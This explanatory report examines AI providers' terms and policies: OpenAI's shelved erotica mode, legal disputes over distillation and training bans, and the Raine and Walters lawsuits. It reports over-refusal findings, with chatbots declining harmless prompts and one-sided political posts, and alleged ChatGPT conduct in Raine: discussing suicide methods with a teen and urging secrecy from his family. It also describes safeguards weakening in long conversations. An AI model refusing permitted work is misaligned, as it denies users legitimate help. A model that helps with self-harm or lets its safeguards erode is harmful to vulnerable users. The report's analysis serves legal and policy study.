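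In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned to release the feature that December, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the release again. OpenAI said it wanted to work first on more important things, such as the model's intelligence and personalisation, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). Less than three weeks later OpenAI put the project on hold indefinitely. It wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making any decision, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

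*OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (The Next Web, 2026) gives other reasons for the decision, which the Financial Times had reported. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to reverse this reliably. When they added sexual material to the training data, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, which was hard to filter out. The company's advisers feared that users would become attached to the chatbot in ways that damaged their mental health. Some employees could not see what the feature had to do with OpenAI's mission, and some investors saw a large risk to its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

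The concern about mental health would apply much more to a companion that flirts with a lonely user every night than to a novelist who wants one chapter drafted, and OpenAI could in principle have allowed the chapter while refusing the companion. The engineers' difficulty applies to both uses.

OpenAI also could not reliably tell who was an adult. The software it used to guess users' ages from their behaviour was wrong about one time in ten in internal tests. If it made mistakes at that rate for both adults and minors among 100 million users, 10 million of them under 18, it would open the adult mode to one million minors and close it to nine million adults.

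OpenAI kept using age prediction to restrict what teenagers can access. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that in August 2026 the company began moving every user it detected as under 18 into a version without romantic language. A predictor may be accurate enough for this but not for unlocking erotica, because an adult mistaken for a teenager gets a tamer chatbot, while a teenager mistaken for an adult would get pornography.

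As of September 2026, OpenAI had set no new date for allowing adult content in ChatGPT, and its existing restrictions on erotic content still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### One scene, three companies

A novelist might ask an AI system for an explicit sex scene between a husband and wife, for a book sold to adults. Such a scene is lawful in most democracies.

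A writer who asks Claude for a sex scene breaks the contract. Anthropic's policy forbids users to "depict or request sexual intercourse or sex acts", with no exception for literature. The policy also bars companies that sell writing software built on Claude from offering her the scene.

OpenAI's usage policy forbids sexual violence, intimate content made without consent and anything sexual involving minors, but it does not forbid erotica about consenting adults. ChatGPT may still refuse to write it, because the restriction is in the model's training and behaviour specification. A user complained about this on OpenAI's forum in late 2025, under the title *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. Altman had announced that explicit content would be allowed, but when the user asked ChatGPT about the change, it replied that it would never allow explicit content again.

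If she asks Grok, she will probably get her scene. Davidson and colleagues found no clause on sexually explicit content in xAI's terms, and TechSpot describes Grok as famous for its "Spicy mode" and looser guardrails. People have also used Grok to make sexual images of real women without their consent.

Neither OpenAI's terms nor xAI's forbid the scene, so a reader who compared only the terms would expect ChatGPT and Grok to treat the novelist the same way.

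### How often models refuse too much

Over-refusal means that a model declines a request that its own rules allow. ChatGPT's refusal of the novelist counts only if a novel is an "appropriate context". Researchers usually measure over-refusal with clearer cases. *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, uses 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a program. It also includes 200 harmful prompts for comparison. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts.

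Cui, Chiang and colleagues built a much larger test, *OR-Bench* (2024). They had a model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that sounded similar, and used other models to remove any that were still harmful. This gave them 80,000 prompts. Among the 32 models they tested, those that refused more of the harmful requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too.

Both tests use prompts designed to provoke mistakes, so Llama 2 would have refused far fewer than 38% of everyday requests. The models are also old, so their scores are weak evidence about today's chatbots. The trade-off between the two kinds of error is the more lasting result, because it also arises whenever someone sets a classifier's threshold.

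Over-refusal matters more when it favours one side of an argument. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, compared six chatbots' policies with international human rights law. They concluded that the rules on hate speech and misinformation were too vague and too broad. They then tried 140 prompts on controversial subjects, none of which asked for hate speech, and the chatbots refused 40%. Every chatbot declined to write a post against letting transgender women compete in women's sport, while most agreed to write one in favour. The think tank's 2025 report also covered national AI laws, which can also push companies towards refusing.

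### May a company choose what its model writes?

Defenders of these limits usually argue that providers are private businesses. A bookshop can decline to stock erotica without infringing anyone's freedom to read it, because customers can go to another shop. Constitutional guarantees such as the First Amendment in the United States restrain governments and generally leave companies free to decide what they publish. Providers also bear some of the consequences of how people use their systems. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, which makes it hard to argue that the company must also offer sexual role-play.

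Critics object that the comparison with a bookshop fails because of scale. More than a billion people use AI, and a few companies write the rules for most of them. Many of these people never chose a provider, because they use the model through an email program or an academic publisher's website. When investors at one company decide that erotica isn't worth the risk, the decision affects far more writers than a bookseller's refusal to stock it would. OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. When it published its 2025 Model Spec, it wrote that its models should help users make their own best decisions and not steer them with an agenda.

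The objection is strongest where users have no alternative. The novelist can switch to Grok or run an open-weight model on her own computer. Switching did not help the person who wanted a post about women's sport in 2024, because all six chatbots refused. Nor can it help a researcher who wants to know whether ChatGPT's safeguards work, because the researcher has to test ChatGPT itself. The bookshop defence therefore justifies Anthropic's ban on erotica fairly well but does little to justify a ban on unsolicited safety testing. That ban has to be justified by the danger of the tests themselves.

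### What a blocked or banned user can do

A user has few ways to appeal the refusal of a single request. Anthropic provides an email address and a feedback button for reporting outputs that seem inaccurate, biased or harmful, but its policy does not promise to review individual blocks. Customers in the cyber programme have more recourse. Anthropic's approval email lists things to check if blocks continue, and customers can then escalate the problem.

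People who lose an account have more recourse. OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has made a mistake in enforcing its policy, and it promises to "work to make things right". Anthropic also considers appeals, and if it has asked someone for an identity document, it can check the record held by the verification company Persona. Neither company's usage policy sets a deadline for a decision or offers outside review, though European law requires more of some services.

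The wait can disrupt the work of someone who uses the model every day. Anthropic forbids a banned user to open a new account or use an existing one, and forbids a colleague to lend access. Even a user who was banned by mistake breaks the policy by getting back to work in any of these ways.

OpenAI promises appeals for mistakes in enforcing its policy, but a failed verification is not an enforcement action. A person banned for running a scam can therefore appeal. According to the support reply on OpenAI's forum, an applicant who had passed the identity check but failed the cyber programme's verification could not appeal.

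## Can the terms be enforced in court? The ban on training rival models

A provider can refuse a request or close an account without going to court. It needs a court only to get compensation, or an order against someone it can no longer reach through its product. It is most likely to need one to enforce the ban on using a model's answers to train a competing model. OpenAI's terms of March 2023 forbade customers to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have had similar clauses.

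*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientist Henderson and the Stanford law professor Lemley, argues that US courts may well refuse to enforce such clauses. Some of the argument's premises are much more secure than others.

### Distillation and the accusations

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer writes a large number of prompts, collects a stronger model's answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A developer can also do it to another company's model with ordinary access, without breaking into a server, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a guide by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained a small version of Meta's Llama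 on answers from an OpenAI model and got a model, Alpaca, that behaved much like ChatGPT.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had some evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models in breach of its terms. ITPro's *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI’s content* reported that David Sacks, the US government's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence". In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Moonshot, of doing the same with its models. It said they had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).

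Anthropic has had a similar dispute with xAI, an American rival whose access to Claude it cut off in January 2026. WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) describes allegations that xAI kept training on Claude's answers, possibly through personal accounts and the coding service Blackbox AI.

Anthropic took its complaint about the Chinese companies to the public and to governments. According to Fortune (2026), it argued that they had undermined US export controls as well as its terms, and called for "rapid, coordinated action" by industry and policymakers. In 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model maker that had asked a court to enforce its use restrictions. There seems to be no reliable report since then of a large developer suing over distillation.

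### Did the user agree to anything?

Suppose a start-up in Chicago subscribes to a provider's model, asks it half a million programming questions and trains a coding assistant on the answers. To sue for breach of contract, the provider must first show that the start-up accepted its terms.

Whether US courts treat the terms as binding depends largely on how the website presented them. If the user had to tick a box or click "I agree" (a "clickwrap"), courts generally find a contract. If the terms were just posted somewhere on the site (a "browsewrap"), the user is usually not bound. Many sites instead state next to the login button that anyone who continues accepts the terms. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, placed these "sign-in wraps" between the two.

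Anthropic requires people to accept its terms when they create an account, so a start-up that used Claude would probably have a contract with Anthropic. A provider with a weaker sign-up procedure could fix it by adding a tick box. Henderson and Lemley concede this, and this part of their argument does little to weaken the largest providers' case.

The provider has more trouble enforcing its terms against people who never had an account. As of October 2024, anyone could use a version of ChatGPT without logging in. Earlier that year, in *Meta v. Bright Data*, a federal court in California held that Meta's terms did not stop a company from collecting public Facebook and Instagram posts, because it could do so without logging in.

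A contract also binds only the people who made it. If the start-up publishes its half-million answers and a second company trains on them, the second company has made no promise to the provider. The provider might sue the start-up for passing the answers on, but AI companies generally let users share outputs, and the start-up may have no money. This limit on who is bound is probably the strongest part of the "mirage" argument because it follows from settled contract law.

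### What the provider owns

A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work without permission, so the provider could sue the second company if it owned the copyright in the start-up's half a million answers. But US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office's 2023 guidance gives the example of a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user chooses the subject and style, but the system determines the rhymes and words, so neither the user nor the provider is the poem's legal author. Many of the start-up's answers would therefore have no copyright owner.

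Providers also often give away whatever rights they might have in the outputs. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined the terms of 86 products, collected in the first half of 2025. Under 66% of them, the user owned any copyright in the outputs. Under 63%, the provider kept a non-exclusive licence, which lets it use an output but gives it no right to stop others from using it.

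Anthropic's terms differ slightly because they assign outputs to users only if the users comply with the contract. A start-up that trained a rival model on Claude's answers would arguably lose the assignment, but Anthropic would gain nothing from this unless copyright protected the answers.

Newman and Sawicki doubt that the Copyright Office's position is permanent. If courts began to recognise copyright in machine-written text, a provider could rewrite its terms to claim it. Four of the 86 products already had terms claiming copyright in the output.

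### Does copyright law displace the contract?

Without a copyright, the provider has to rely on its contract with the start-up. State law governs contracts, and federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, some state-law claims. Section 301(a) of the Copyright Act preempts a state-law right if it covers the kind of material that copyright deals with and is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy or adapt a work. Most courts ask whether the state-law claim has an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, but they disagree about whether the user's promise counts as an extra element.

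In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone directory on disc and put its listings online, although the licence forbade commercial use. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Chicago, enforced the licence even though copyright did not protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract affects only its parties, whereas a copyright affects everyone.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, reached the opposite result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of copying the transcriptions through another company and showing them in search results, which drew visitors away from Genius. Google said it had paid the owners of the lyrics. Genius did not own them, so it could not sue for copyright infringement and relied on its terms of service, which prohibited the copying. The court rejected the claim because Genius was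 using a contract to get the control over copying that the Copyright Act reserves for copyright owners.

Other appeals courts have taken positions on whether copyright law displaces contracts, though not always clearly. In 2017, the legal scholar Guy Rub counted five that did not let it do so.

| Federal appeals court | Approach | Likely result for the training ban |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh | Follows its own decision in *ProCD* | Survives |
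| Fifth, Eleventh and Federal | On Rub's list with the Seventh | Probably survives |
| Ninth | Also on Rub's list, but Henderson and Lemley think it may have changed course | Uncertain |
| Second and Sixth | Reject *ProCD* | Probably fails |

Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost identical to the Genius case. In both, a company that does not own the text uses its terms to control who may copy it and for what purpose. But a provider could point out that Genius displayed its lyrics to anyone who visited the site, whereas a provider produces each answer on request for a customer with an account. Genius also objected to Google displaying the same text to the public, while the start-up's customers might never see any of the original answers.

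The provider could also argue that its clause restricts a purpose, not copying itself. Henderson and Lemley accept a version of this argument for other parts of usage policies. They think a ban on impersonating people, for example, has a better chance in court because it concerns privacy and people's control over their name and likeness, not copyright. A judge might find the argument less convincing for the training ban, since a developer cannot train on text without copying it, and the purpose the clause forbids is competition.

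Providers could also avoid preemption if machine-written text falls outside the area that copyright law governs, because section 301(a) would not then preempt the contract. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that no court had decided this question, but they think courts will treat such text like the facts in a book, which also have no human author. Copyright does not protect facts, but preemption can still apply to them because Congress meant to leave them free to use. However, in *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit let a claim over a stolen idea go ahead on the ground that ideas are outside the area that copyright law governs.

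A court can also reject a contract claim because it would obstruct the purposes of the Copyright Act, even if section 301(a) does not cover the claim. Judge William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, did this in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). The social network X had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling X users' public posts. X did not own the posts, and Alsup wrote that it was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system". Its terms would have let it exclude people from material that belonged to others or to nobody, and would have prevented anyone from relying on fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

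The same reasoning would apply easily to a training ban. The *ProCD* court did not discuss this kind of preemption, so even courts that follow *ProCD* could adopt Alsup's approach, though a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Alsup also made clear that he was dealing with terms imposed on millions of users, not a contract that two experienced businesses had negotiated.

If the ban survived preemption, a court could still refuse to enforce it on public policy grounds. States that allow agreements not to compete generally expect them to have limits in time and place, and the training bans have none. Henderson and Lemley also see "a certain hypocrisy" in companies that defend training on the public's data as fair use and then forbid others to train on theirs. A provider could reply that it pays for the computing power behind every answer and that the start-up remains free to learn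 from other sources. That is a reasonable argument for charging more for the answers, but a weaker one for forbidding the start-up to compete however much it pays.

### What a provider could win

A court that enforced the ban would have to decide what the breach had cost the provider. Contract damages are meant to put the provider in the position it would have been in if the start-up had kept its promise. Suppose the start-up paid $40,000 for the model's answers. If it had obeyed the ban, it might not have bought them, and the provider would have earned $40,000 less. To recover anything, the provider would have to show that it lost customers to the new coding assistant, and that they left because of what the assistant had learned from the provider's model, not because it was cheaper.

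An injunction would be more useful, particularly one that ordered the start-up to delete its model. Fastcase, a legal database company, has asked for a similar order in a lawsuit against Alexi, which sells AI legal research. Fastcase licensed its data to Alexi in 2021. According to Proskauer (2025), the licence did not allow Alexi to publish or distribute the data, and Fastcase alleges that Alexi used it to train and run a competing product. LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks* reports that Fastcase wants a permanent injunction, the destruction of the trained model's weights, damages and Alexi's profits. Alexi denies any breach.

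Fastcase is in a better position than a chatbot provider would be, because it had a specific licence with a known business customer, which is closer to the kind of contract that Alsup set aside. Even if Fastcase wins, a court might still not order the same remedy under terms that millions of people accept with a click.

Providers could also try claims outside contract law, but Henderson and Lemley expect little from them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, no longer helps much because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not violate it merely by misusing a system they are allowed to enter. Trade secret law permits reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it), although it is unclear whether distillation qualifies.

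On February 26, 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, alleging that extracting data from a generative AI system was both trade secret theft and a breach of contract, according to a legal commentary from Rutgers at the time.

Anthropic might have a stronger case over the conduct it described in 2026 than under the training ban. Henderson and Lemley think claims against people who get around a normal login are better established. If a company opened thousands of accounts under false names, Anthropic could sue over the deception without asking a court to decide who may train models on Claude's answers.

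### Open-weight licences

The start-up could avoid the provider's servers by downloading an open-weight model, but many of these models have licences that restrict their use. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped this rule with Llama 3.1 in 2024 and instead required developers to start the name of any model they built from it with "Llama".

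Ordinary open-source licences are enforceable because programmers own the copyright in their code. Someone who breaks the conditions loses permission to copy the code and becomes liable for infringement. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this works for a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. An automated process sets these numbers, rather than a person choosing each one. Copyright also excludes methods of operation, which is arguably all the weights are.

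A provider could argue that copyright should protect its weights because it protects compiled software, which is also just numbers. But a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, and nobody writes weights in any comparable form. The provider might instead claim that the model is a compressed version of a dataset it had creatively assembled. It would then be agreeing with the authors suing AI companies, who say the models contain copies of their books. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can run the model with other software.

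The provider may still have a contract with anyone who clicked "I agree" before downloading, as Meta requires on its official site. But other people upload the same models elsewhere, sometimes without the licence, and those who download these copies have agreed to nothing. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted unofficial copies of the first Llama, but gave up as copies spread and some recipients contested the notices. If the robotics company that puzzled over "heavy machinery" got Llama 2 from such a site, Meta might have had no way to enforce the clause.

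These conclusions are predictions about how judges would rule. A court could decide that choosing the data and the training method is creative enough for copyright. Until one does, a government that relies on open-weight licences to prevent misuse takes a considerable risk.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers to put hidden markings in the images, video and audio their systems generate, so that people can trace where the content came from. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require by contract that the company keep the marking function. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled it, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The legislature later postponed the Act's start from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

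Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone could enforce the required term, so they call this a best-effort approach that gives people very little incentive to comply. Their criticism is somewhat too strong, because the Act itself requires a licensee to stop using the system once the provider has revoked the licence. That statutory duty would apply even if a court found the contract term unenforceable.

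The criticism is more convincing for open-weight models. The 96 hours begin only when the provider discovers the change, and a provider rarely knows what people do with a model on their own computers. Someone who got a copy from a third party may not be a licensee.

### What companies can settle by their own terms

Newman and Sawicki seem at first to contradict this. They argue that AI companies can use terms and conditions to resolve or avoid many of the legal questions that scholars and legislators are still debating. In their sample, 55% of the terms contained an arbitration clause, 51% waived class actions and 84% fixed or capped damages. US courts enforce most such clauses.

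The two papers are largely about different clauses, and Newman and Sawicki accept in a footnote that restrictions on use will not achieve what companies want from them. An arbitration clause takes away the user's right to go to court, and people can generally give up their own rights by contract. To stop the second company from training on published answers, the provider would need a right against a company that never dealt with it, and no contract with the start-up can create one. The terms are therefore much more useful to a provider defending itself against an injured user's lawsuit than to one that wants to sue a rival.

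Newman and Sawicki's data suggest one way a provider could improve its chances against the start-up. Of the 86 sets of terms, 70 specified where disputes must be heard, most often in northern California, where many AI companies have their headquarters. This is convenient for their lawyers, but it means that disputes over the training ban would be heard in the Ninth Circuit, where the law on preemption is uncertain. The terms also most often chose California law, which is unusually restrictive of agreements not to compete. A provider that cared mainly about distillation could choose Chicago courts and Illinois law instead. Federal courts upheld clauses of this kind 88% of the time in one sample of 658 decisions, and nearly all the providers could change their terms without asking their users.

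Terms can also influence people who would win in court. Newman and Sawicki cite research which found that non-compete agreements affected employees' behaviour even where the law did not enforce them. The same seems to happen in AI. One prominent researcher reportedly left Google because it had trained a model on ChatGPT's answers, which Google denied. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". It removed the sentence after objections from researchers testing whether models reproduce copyrighted images. Such warnings are more likely to deter people who read the terms and want to comply than someone opening a thousand accounts under false names.

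### Why providers ban instead of suing

A large AI company can afford to sue, but a ruling that its terms are enforceable would also help the many websites that now forbid AI companies to train on their content. In a lawsuit that Fortune (2026) described in September, music publishers allege that Anthropic scraped lyrics from sites such as Musixmatch, whose user agreement prohibits it. If Anthropic persuaded a court that DeepSeek must obey Claude's terms, the owners of such sites could cite the decision against Anthropic. A judgment against a company in China would also be hard to collect.

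A provider can avoid these problems by refusing to serve the customer. It does not have to prove that a contract exists, that copyright law doesn't override the contract or that it has lost money. Businesses in the United States may generally choose whom they deal with, and competition law seldom requires them to serve a rival. When LinkedIn tried to stop the data company hiQ from collecting public profiles, a court rejected hiQ's antitrust claims, although it temporarily barred LinkedIn from blocking hiQ on other grounds. If a provider bans a customer by mistake, the customer has to bring the lawsuit, under terms the provider wrote. European consumer law gives some users more protection.

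Providers can also make their models less useful for distillation. OpenAI hides the intermediate steps that its reasoning models write, which a rival could use to teach its own model to reason. In September 2024 it began threatening to ban users who tried to trick a model into revealing these steps. As long as the steps stay hidden, a rival cannot train on them, even if no court ever enforces a clause against such tricks.

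Account bans have limits too. Distillation is hard to recognise from a single request. A company that loses its account can try to use someone else's, as xAI allegedly did. Even if Anthropic closed every fraudulent account it found, whoever had saved the 16 million exchanges could still train on them.

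## Terms of service as a defence: Raine v. OpenAI

A provider that never sues over its terms of service can still use them as a defence when someone sues it. OpenAI did so in a case about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued the company and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. In November OpenAI answered that Adam had broken its terms.

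Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025, describes how he began confiding in it about his anxiety and then about suicide. The Raines allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

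The Raines' main claims are for strict product liability, which makes a company that sells a defective product pay for the injuries the defect causes, however careful it was. They say that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn people of the dangers. They also claim negligence, for which they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. They want damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to protect minors and other vulnerable users.

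### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI argued that if the death had a cause, it was wholly or partly Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as Futurism quotes the filing. The company pointed to three rules. Users under 18 needed the consent of a parent or guardian. The terms also required everyone to follow the usage policies, which prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. Users were also forbidden to bypass the service's safeguards, as OpenAI says Adam did, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

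OpenAI also cited a clause under which use of the service is "at your sole risk", and it disputed that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times in about nine months. According to Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the company also said that he had shown risk factors before he used the product. The amended complaint gives that claim some support, because it quotes a message in which Adam wrote that he had felt suicidal since he was about 11. A company can still be liable for making an existing danger worse, but the Raines will have to show that ChatGPT did so.

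The terms probably give OpenAI little protection as a contract. Even if clicking to accept them formed an agreement, California lets minors disaffirm most contracts. Adam's parents are also suing for their own loss, and they did not accept the terms. American courts rarely let a company use standard terms to escape strict liability for physical injuries.

The terms may help OpenAI more as evidence of how Adam used ChatGPT. A jury can reduce damages for the injured person's share of the fault, and a manufacturer is generally not liable for misuse it could not reasonably have foreseen. But OpenAI banned the use of ChatGPT for self-harm because it expected some people to try it, and required parental consent because it expected teenagers to sign up. The more precisely a usage policy describes a dangerous use, the harder it is for the provider to call that use unforeseeable. Defendants usually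 list every defence they might need, so OpenAI may not rely much on unforeseeability at trial.

### The family's answer

The Raines argue that OpenAI could see what was happening and kept serving their son anyway. According to their original complaint, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, and ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. ChatGPT's mentions are weaker evidence than the flags, because a message giving a suicide hotline number also mentions suicide. Even if most flags across the whole service are wrong, more than 200 on one teenager's account are hard to dismiss as chance errors.

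Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's systems never ended any of these conversations, although they could block other requests. ChatGPT refused when Adam asked for a picture of a famous person, and it routinely refuses to reproduce copyrighted books. The family argues that if OpenAI could enforce its rules on pictures and books, it chose not to enforce its rule on self-harm.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system gave a photograph that Adam uploaded on the day he died a score of 0% for self-harm risk. This complicates the argument, because the score makes it easier to argue that the safeguards were defective but harder to argue that OpenAI recognised the danger that day and ignored it. Strict liability does not require proof that OpenAI knew of the danger, so the score weakens that claim less than it weakens a claim that the company acted deliberately.

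The family can also cite OpenAI's own account of how its safeguards fail. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Earlier that month it had published new test results for GPT-4o, the model that Adam used. GPT-4o responded correctly to every request for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but only 73.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. These tests don't measure how often the safeguards fail in everyday use. But by March 2025 Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, so he was having the kind of long conversations in which OpenAI says its safeguards can be less reliable.

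These facts also bear on whether he "got around" the safeguards. A user who tricks a model into answering has arguably broken the rule, but the case against him is much weaker if the safeguards wore off as he kept talking to it.

### The Model Spec as evidence

The amended complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's behaviour specification. The family's lawyers quote three versions of it and argue that OpenAI weakened a safeguard with each change.

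| Date | How the rules treated self-harm | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Listed it as inappropriate content | Refuse, for example with "I can't answer that" |
| May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o | Included it in guidance on mental health | Let users "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation" |
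| February 2025, two months before Adam died | Placed it under "Take extra care in risky situations", not under "disallowed content" | Acknowledge the user's feelings, "try to prevent imminent real-world harm", give crisis resources when appropriate, and never quit the conversation |

Both later versions also prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The lawyers argue that this rule contradicted the instruction to stay in the conversation, and that OpenAI changed the rules to keep people using ChatGPT for longer.

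The 2022 rule was probably narrower than the complaint suggests. The complaint reads it as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the rule defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts. A boy who writes that life feels meaningless has not asked for such material. OpenAI also had a respectable reason for telling the model not to end the conversation, since a flat refusal may leave a person in crisis with no one to talk to. The complaint itself cites clinicians who recommended something in between. They wanted ChatGPT to respond to any suicidal thought by saying that it was not human and could not give the support the person needed, and by directing the person to someone they trusted or to a crisis line.

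The family does not need to prove that the 2022 rule was better for every user. If ChatGPT followed the Model Spec when it kept Adam talking, they can argue that OpenAI chose a dangerous design. If it broke the Model Spec when it discussed suicide methods with him, they can argue that OpenAI failed to make its product follow a rule the company considered necessary. OpenAI can cite the same rule as evidence that it took care, which may help against the negligence claim but is a much weaker defence against strict liability.

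A published rule is only indirect evidence of how a model behaves. The complaint says OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT through the Model Spec, but a new version of the document does not by itself change a model. GPT-4o was nine months old when the February 2025 version came out, and the Raines would have to show when, if ever, the new wording changed the model Adam was using. Their lawyers point out that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. That increase fits their theory, but it would also fit a crisis that was worsening for other reasons. OpenAI's training records would be better evidence, and the family can ask for them in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents.

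In its usage policy, OpenAI told users, including Adam, not to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, but in the Model Spec it told ChatGPT to stay with a user who brought up the subject. The two instructions are compatible if the user only talks about his feelings. But a teenager in distress is unlikely to know when talking becomes a violation, and ChatGPT had instructions not to end the conversation.

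### Why warnings worked in Walters v. OpenAI

Six months before it answered the Raines' complaint, OpenAI won a case in which its warnings mattered a great deal. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary with the false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the suit as apparently the first of its kind.

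Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. She gave three independent reasons, as Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and as a public figure he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Third, he had not shown any recoverable damages.

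The warnings were central to the first reason. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the judge as saying that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it could get facts wrong. Riehl also admitted that he had not believed the accusation, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). OpenAI's lawyers also used the warnings as evidence that the company had not been negligent, according to BigLaw Reporter's *OpenAI wins landmark defamation case over ChatGPT's alleged false output*.

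The warnings worked as a defence because defamation depends on what a reader understands. If Riehl did not believe that Walters had embezzled money, he had no reason to think worse of Walters. The warnings did not work as a contract, since Walters had agreed to nothing in that conversation and OpenAI's terms with Riehl could not take away Walters's right to sue.

A physical injury does not depend on belief in the same way. Someone who has read a warning that a ladder may collapse will still fall if it does, and the manufacturer may have to explain why it did not build a stronger one. A warning is a better answer to the Raines' claim that OpenAI failed to warn, but only if it described the danger that Adam faced. The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" gives a journalist reason to check a summary, but a parent would not learn from it that the safeguards may weaken after hours of conversation.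 OpenAI did not publish its post about that until four months after Adam's death.

The two users also differed. Riehl was a working journalist who doubted what he read and could check it. Adam was 16, and his parents say he had come to trust ChatGPT more than anyone. *Walters* might have ended differently if Riehl had believed the summary and published it, so a warning may not always protect providers, even in defamation cases. The ruling also came from a Georgia trial court, so it does not bind a California judge.

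### Where the litigation stands

*Raine* is now one of many similar cases. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped it with 11 others so that one court could manage them together, and paused them all until a judge was assigned to the group (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). On December 1 the group had 33 cases (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT was defective or how far Adam's alleged breach of the terms counts as a defence.

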